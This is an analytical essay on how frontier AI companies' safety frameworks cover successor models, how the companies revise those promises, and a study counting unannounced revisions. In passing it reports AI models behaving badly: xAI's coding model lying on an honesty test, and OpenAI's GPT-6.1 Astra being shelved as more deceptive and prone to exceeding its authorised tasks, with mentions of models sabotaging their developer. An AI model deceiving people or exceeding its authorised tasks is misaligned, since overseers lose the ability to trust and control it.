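Some fine-tunes make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. For example, a company might train a version that no longer refuses harmful requests and give it to selected customers. This version may meet neither of Google's conditions, because both depend on an increase in capability. The earlier capability tests may still be valid, since companies often run them on versions that rarely refuse, but the protections have changed. OpenAI's rule suits this case better, because a change in how the company offers a model counts if the Safeguards Report no longer fits.

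In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. It's unclear whether Google would count the smaller model as new. It has its own training run, but much of its ability comes from the larger model's run. If it does count as new, it may still not be a frontier model, which for Google means one whose general abilities are near or above those of its other models. Google says it may check models below the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment, but doesn't promise to.

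Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a distilled model weaker than the last one assessed would usually not have needed a new assessment until the six months were up. OpenAI's list includes distilled models only if they show an "unexpectedly" significant increase in capability. Read literally, that excludes a model whose increase OpenAI had planned, though the general rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold would still apply to it.

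A longer-thinking mode doesn't change a model's weights. The model uses more computation for each answer, which can greatly improve its answers to hard problems. Anthropic's effective compute measured gains from pretraining, so it would have missed this kind of improvement, and only the six-month clause would have caught it. Google and OpenAI try to address this at the first assessment. Google aims to test with the amount of thinking that later systems built on the model are likely to use, and OpenAI tests at the highest-capability settings. This works as long as the company doesn't later offer a setting beyond what it tested.

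The rules differ most over models that a company uses only internally. Google requires a full assessment for external release and runs parts of its process during development "as appropriate". If a model has reached a relevant threshold, Google also requires a review before staff use it for certain high-risk purposes, such as automating AI research. Anthropic's 2024 trigger applied whether or not a model was released. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already analysed, but sets no deadline for making that determination.

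OpenAI has been moving the trigger for its safety requirements from release towards training. In August 2026, it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If OpenAI adopts the September proposal as a commitment, whether a release counts as new will matter less, because the duty will arise during training.

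### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, the longer-thinking mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which criticises AI companies and had asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

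A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google had published an account of those evaluations in November, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). When the Midas Project asked again, the company added that further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of the new model. Gallagher concludes that for seven days people had apparently been using an unannounced frontier model, while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

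This dispute is mainly about interpretation. Google's framework covered updates as well as new models. As Gallagher quotes the rule, Google had to evaluate an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and the change in the ARC-AGI-2 score is hard to call immaterial. The comparison exaggerates the update's effect because it sets a longer-thinking mode against a standard model. But Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a document of benchmark results for the updated mode, also reports gold-medal-level performance on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad. An improvement in chemistry is at least a reason to reassess the risk of chemical weapons.

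Google may have kept its promise to test by running thorough further evaluations without publishing the results. Version 3.1 of the framework contains no general promise to publish them, and without publication nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise to test.

Version 3.1 came out two months after the dispute, and it would make Google's position easier to defend. The wording Gallagher quotes from the earlier rule matches only the condition about improved performance. Version 3.1 also has the condition about Google's own belief, so Google could now accept that Deep Think had improved greatly and still conclude that it owed no full assessment. And if Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the same foundational training run as Gemini 3 Pro, they count as one model under the April definition.

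### GPT-4.1 and Grok Code Fast 1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the system card it usually publishes at launch. It told critics that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, implying that its practice of publishing system cards did not extend to this kind of model.

The answer is reasonable as an argument about risk. OpenAI wrote in the framework it published that month that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a less advanced model was unlikely to pose them. The answer is weaker as an argument about disclosure. The framework gives examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, and it promises public results only for "major deployments", which it doesn't define either. The older White House commitments don't settle whether OpenAI should have published a report on GPT-4.1. If their frontier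 stays fixed at its July 2023 level, they called for a report as long as the release was significant, but if the frontier moves as models improve, they probably didn't cover GPT-4.1.

xAI also relied on scope, but with a much clearer rule against it. In August 2025 it published a fuller version of its safety framework, which included a numerical limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

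This argument has some merit, because a test of whether a model lies in conversation may reveal little about a tool that mostly edits programs. Gallagher replies that the limit was meant to guard against loss of control, and that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do. The timing also counts against xAI. It had published the rule only a week before, and could have included an exception for coding models if it expected to need one. An exception that first appears with the model that needs it is very hard to distinguish from a breach. The limit seems to have remained in use for general models, and xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent.

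### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. People disagreed about how to interpret the Preparedness Framework's safeguard requirements for that classification, but nobody disputed that the model was new or that the framework covered it.

For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework lists security controls, protections against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself pursues harmful aims. It requires the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy,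 the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The text gives OpenAI a little support. The entry on High cybersecurity mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but the safeguards listed beside it are not conditional on that ability. In a separate table of abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet formally track, the response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. This could cover every High model, or only High models that also have long-range autonomy. The cybersecurity entry applies most directly, however, and the critics have the better reading of it.

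Under OpenAI's reading, the duty to apply the safeguards may also never arise if they depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. Six months later, OpenAI took the opposite approach to uncertainty about Astra and treated the model as possibly Critical because it could not rule this out.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI disputed this. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, mentions no ruling or penalty and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

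The California law now applies to a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 and named as its framework under that law. Its middle level for cyberattacks closely follows the High threshold that GPT-5.3-Codex reached, but OpenAI lists no safeguards for that level and promises only "appropriate" measures. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the disputed wording remains a voluntary commitment. A critic making the same complaint about a later model under California law would have much less text to rely on.

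## Promises the company may rewrite

A company that dislikes what its safety framework requires of a new model doesn't have to argue about the wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. It can change the framework. Some critics conclude that a policy its author can rewrite does not bind successor models at all. Their argument has three premises:

- A promise covers a future model only if it is still in force when the model arrives.
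- The company may change the promise at any time before then.
- The company has most reason to change it when a new model would otherwise trigger a costly requirement.

If all three are true, the promise is least reliable when people need it most.

The first two premises, about what the documents allow, are hard to dispute. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document" and intends to update it continually. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a trust, and the company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore publish a weaker rule and release a model under it the same day.

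The third premise, about incentives, leaves out what a company loses by changing a promise. Staff may resign, and customers and legislators may trust the company less. Suppose a company loses d for each week of delay, would need w weeks to build the missing safeguard, and would lose A through reduced trust if it rewrote the rule instead. It loses less by rewriting when d × w > A. If d is 10 and A is 100, the company will accept a six-week delay, a loss of 60, but will rewrite a rule that would delay its next model for a year, a loss of 520. With this loss of trust included, the argument predicts that safety frameworks will cause short delays and that companies will amend them before they cause long ones.

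### Anthropic's revisions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy is a good test of the argument because it is the oldest of the frameworks and has a public changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the original September 2023 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that if Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards, it would have to pause until the safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals did.

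The list below pairs each main revision that changed the requirements for later models with a model that followed soon after. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still gives version 3.4 as the latest.

| Version and date | Change | A model that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers ASL-3 protections by itself | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 |
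| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes more insiders | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic ends its unilateral commitment to pause | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Anthropic reworks the threshold for automated AI research | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
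| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Anthropic reworks the threshold for automated AI research again | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |

The March 2025 change removed an approaching deadline. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below. Opus 4, released seven weeks later, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections, so under the old promise Anthropic would have needed its ASL-4 tests by then. Instead, the company promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also described two higher thresholds in the same revision, but for state weapons programmes it said only that it expected to require ASL-4 protections, and left their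 content to a future update.

Anthropic made the May revision eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the only insiders the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. The other risk that called for ASL-3 security, from models that automate research, mostly involved a model sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

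The date alone is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the rule for the sake of Opus 4. The company's previous major model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out 87 days before Opus 4. If releases are 87 days apart, a revision on a random day has about a 9 per cent chance of falling within the eight days before the next release. With eight revisions since 2023, the chance of at least one falling that close to a release is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53 per cent. The content of the revision is stronger evidence, because Anthropic narrowed a standard just before releasing the first model that had to meet it. The stated reason may still be right. Knowing whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard in time would settle most of the dispute, but that information is not in the changelog entry.

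Through all of these changes, Anthropic kept its central promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, 29 months after first making it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its plans for improving safeguards became "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". Purnell's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals*, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead.

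The rewrite also changed what Anthropic would do if a later model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from thieves working for a state. Anthropic also expected to have to show in writing that it had reduced the risks from the model's own goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 instead makes security of roughly that strength a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment, improve its search for jailbreaks, and publish an externally reviewed Risk Report. For models that help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4 protections. Version 3.0 replaces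 these with protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

Three months later, Anthropic changed the definition of that weapons threshold. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team to make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current wording requires a more capable model, which has to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, but the harm now only has to be comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic said the new definition better matched the threat it was concerned about. In July, when the definition was less than three months old, the company used it to decide that Opus 5 had not reached the threshold. The decision might have been different under the earlier definition.

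Some of the 2026 revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it had redacted part of a public report. But version 3.4 also let the company share the unredacted reports with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. The stricter rules mostly concern reporting and review, and Anthropic loosened other rules, including the ones that could have stopped a model.

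### The case for dropping the pause, and the case against

Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the overall risk from AI. If a careful developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer could then no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

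When it announced version 3.0, the company also said that testing often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without a state's help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

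Holden Karnofsky gave a different kind of reason, that the old rules affected judgement inside the company. When finding a dangerous ability in a model can halt the business, the people evaluating the model are under pressure to conclude that it lacks the ability. Anthropic faced a decision like this in November 2025, when it relied partly on its staff survey to conclude that Opus 4.5 could not automate an entry-level researcher. Nothing shows that the survey was biased, but such pressure could affect that kind of evidence.

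In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. This helps answer the charge of bad faith, but it also weakens the case for the rewrite. If the old policy already allowed for reckless competitors, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and used the exception when needed. It would then have had to show that the exception applied, whereas under the new policy the burden is mostly on outsiders to show that a duty to delay exists.

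Williams and Freund supported the change on balance, because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also noted that the new reports and goals, though valuable for transparency, still relied largely on what the company chose to report about itself.

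On this view, a safety framework can oblige a company to explain its decisions and make its changes easier to see, but it can't tell the public what the next model will be allowed to do. Goals that aren't binding can still lead to real work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and then removed it from the roadmap. The completed goal doesn't oblige Anthropic to use the method on later models, so any duty to do so has to come from another part of its policy.

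Competition also gives a company a reason to rewrite a rule before it applies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found from Anthropic's stock market listing documents that the company's core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. If that is right, a promise to pause when AI begins to accelerate AI research would stop the company just as the plan its business depends on began to work.

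### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new rules to this case. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering, it disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based the determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the expected pace of progress across many models can meet the threshold.

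The policy sets this part of the threshold at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Because gains multiply from year to year, doubling the rate means squaring the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

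Anthropic revised this definition twice in the months before it made the determination. Version 3.0 used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. Version 3.4 compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace the company has observed without much help from AI, and with the pace it would expect now without such help. Under the July revision, Anthropic also cannot have met the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate.

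The August Risk Report covered the company's models up to 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. In it, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. With the estimate so close to two, a small change in the definition could determine whether the threshold had been crossed.

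The November determination gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Once meeting the threshold no longer threatened to stop the company, Anthropic declared that it had met it, relying on a forecast without waiting for proof. But the admission also had milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model with this ability until it had security against state-level thieves. Under the current policy, the finding puts the company's plans into effect and requires outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models and has significant redactions, but it creates no general duty to pause.

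### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay its models only in cases that depend on its competitors. One is when Anthropic is clearly ahead. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

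These clauses leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic has three serious rivals, all within a few months of it, and two are careful but the third is not. Anthropic has no duty to delay as the leader, because it isn't clearly ahead. It also has no duty to match the careful companies before continuing, because one rival is careless. This example is probably close to the real situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. In such a race, Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" delaying but has no duty to do so.

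OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model. It added a clause allowing it to lower its requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards can do less to reduce the danger once a dangerous system is widely available elsewhere.

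OpenAI's requirements apply unless a careless rival gives it grounds to relax them, while Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it is well ahead or all its rivals are careful. OpenAI's version protects the public more, because the safeguard stays in place when the case is uncertain. But OpenAI could still eventually weaken its safeguards a long way. If its protection is at 10 on a made-up scale and a rival releases a comparable model at 2, OpenAI could drop to any level above 2 and still meet the condition about rivals. Only the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself, would keep the level higher.

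OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed how a model qualifies for release. The old version required a score of "medium" or lower after safeguards, while the new version requires that the safeguards for a High model sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. Three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology, under this standard. The old rules would also have allowed the release if safeguards had lowered the score to medium, so the revision may not have changed the outcome, but it did replace a score with a broader judgement. OpenAI said it wanted clearer criteria for choosing which risks to track and a more practical way to assess safeguards.

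Google DeepMind made its commitments depend on other companies a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued, much as Anthropic later would, that one company's safeguards do little for society if other companies leave the same abilities unguarded.

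Google has added commitments as well as removed them. Under its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its current two-part test has no such numbers. But in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Competitive pressure alone does not easily explain why two companies looking at similar evidence moved in opposite directions, which suggests that some revisions reflect honest disagreement about which risks are severe.

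When companies make their safety promises conditional on one another's behavior, they can weaken their safeguards without breaking a promise. One careless developer may be enough to release the rest from their stricter duties. The same clauses could also help careful companies strengthen their safeguards together, as Anthropic hopes, but only if each can verify what the others are doing.

### Standards that held back a model

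OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence against the third premise. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI held the model back even though it could have relaxed its standards and had a strong commercial reason to do so.

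The company had already stopped some training and internal work in August, when it could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had critical cyber abilities. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Both cases suggest that a company will sometimes put its own rules ahead of its next release.

The events around GPT-6.1 are weaker evidence that a published promise bound OpenAI. As reported, OpenAI stopped the model because it didn't meet the company's own standard for alignment, which OpenAI applies and can change. A model that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company's commercial and safety interests partly overlapped. A harder test would be a model that customers like and that is dangerous only in rare cases. Customers also waited only weeks for a better model in the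 same line, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

Anthropic made a comparable decision two months later. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. He described the delay as proactive and not a response to any security incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic might extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and safeguards. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic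 was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

This went further than some observers had expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's listing documents that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic was again accepting a delay without waiting for its rivals, which fits poorly with its own case for dropping the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei distinguishes stopping AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, from slowing it enough to manage the risks.

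The length of the delay is consistent with the cost argument. The 2025 rule for models that dramatically accelerate research was also meant to improve the security of model weights, but it would have made Anthropic wait until it could stop a state from stealing them, however long that took. In November the company chose a shorter wait, whose length it sets and reviews itself. Six weeks may be all the model needs, but the policy gave readers no way to predict that figure or what the company will do with the model afterward.

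A delay may also cost less than assumed in the argument. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Still, if investors see caution as a sign of good management, a company has less reason to rewrite a rule that requires it. Breaking a promise may also do a company more harm than it used to. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

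Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. He would like legislators to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next. Anthropic describes its own waiting period as experimental, and in his essay Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". The waiting period is not in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could abandon it without the board vote and changelog entry that an amendment to the policy requires.

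### Ratchet clauses

A company can partly protect a promise against its own later revisions by promising never to offer less protection than it does now. Such a ratchet clause covers later models automatically and lets the company change its methods as long as protection doesn't weaken. Anthropic introduced one in version 3.0, which also ended its commitment to pause. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It adds that specifics may change, but it will keep "equally or more robust measures over time".

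Part of this promise has a fixed baseline. The filters that screen conversations for dangerous content must be at least as robust as Anthropic's first such filters, the initial Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could in principle check this by trying the same attacks on a later model's filters and the first ones. Other parts are harder to compare. If Anthropic replaces one security control with another, the company itself judges under the policy whether the new one is equally robust.

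Risk can also rise even if safeguards don't weaken. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If the next model gives far more useful help with the one that gets through, the risk rises although the filter is as good as before. Attackers also improve, but the clause promises protection against attackers as they were when Anthropic set the baseline. Anthropic promises that level of protection and expects to keep this kind of risk low as well, but says it cannot guarantee low risk against attackers who continually adapt.

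Anthropic uses weaker versions of the same idea elsewhere in the policy. It will "strive to avoid" making the goals in its roadmap less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them. After describing a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep following that description or report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Anthropic can therefore weaken the safeguard as long as it eventually tells the public.

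The board can delete even the strong clause, as it can any other sentence in the policy, but the clause makes the record clearer. Without it, Anthropic could give a new model weaker filters and argue that its policy had never fixed a level. To weaken the filters now, the company would have to strike out the words "maintain or improve" or defend the claim that the weaker filters were equally robust. Anthropic added the clause nine months after it excluded most sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers, so the level it now promises to maintain is the narrower one.

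## How much revision goes unannounced

Readers who want to know whether an old promise covers a company's newest model usually start with the company's own list of changes. If the list leaves out a change, they judge the new model by a promise that no longer exists. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for deeper testing. *Silent Revision* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) found that OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions this. Anyone who knew the 2023 text and checked the change log would have expected the old promise to cover o3, which OpenAI released the day after the framework.

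People who read only the current framework can't see what the company used to promise. Zhu points out that an outside auditor who works from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. A model could pass such an audit with fewer protections than its predecessor needed.

### Counting silent changes

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version, which gave Zhu twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

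The pairs contain 710 commitments. For each one in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the corresponding passage in the later version and recorded whether the company had kept the commitment, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then looked for new commitments.

A change is material if it alters the scope of the commitment, its trigger or threshold, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", since that list sets the scope, but not if the list only gives examples.

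For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. There are three possible answers:

- Announced. In 2026 Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and gave both phrases in its change log.
- Partly announced. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent.
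- Silent. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its ASL-2 protections, and never mentioned this in its account of version 3.0.

Partly announced changes are hard to classify, so Zhu calculates two rates. If M is the number of material changes in a revision, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partly announced ones, then:

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

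lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its policy between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It clearly announced 28 of them, including the end of its commitment to pause, partly announced 31, and made 27 silently. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 31 per cent (27 of 86). The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes, is 67 per cent (58 of 86).

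### What companies leave out

The company described its changes for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The unannounced share is 64 per cent if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 per cent if they do not (the lenient rate).

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Separate items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
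|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
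| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the pooled rates leave out its 88 material changes. Counting all of those as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43 per cent.

Longer explanations don't seem to help much. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and left most of the changes unidentified, while Google DeepMind did better with 358 words about version 3.1. Zhu found that the strict rate tends to fall as the number of separate items rises, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But eight revisions are too few to establish this, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover.

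Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 such changes (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, and without those mixed cases the share is 70 per cent. The 75 per cent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of the total. The 75 per cent figure is the right one for someone who wants to know whether a particular old promise still protects them, but it doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

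Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions. By the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. So companies mentioned the topic of a weakening about as often as the topic of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear whether the rule had become weaker or stronger.

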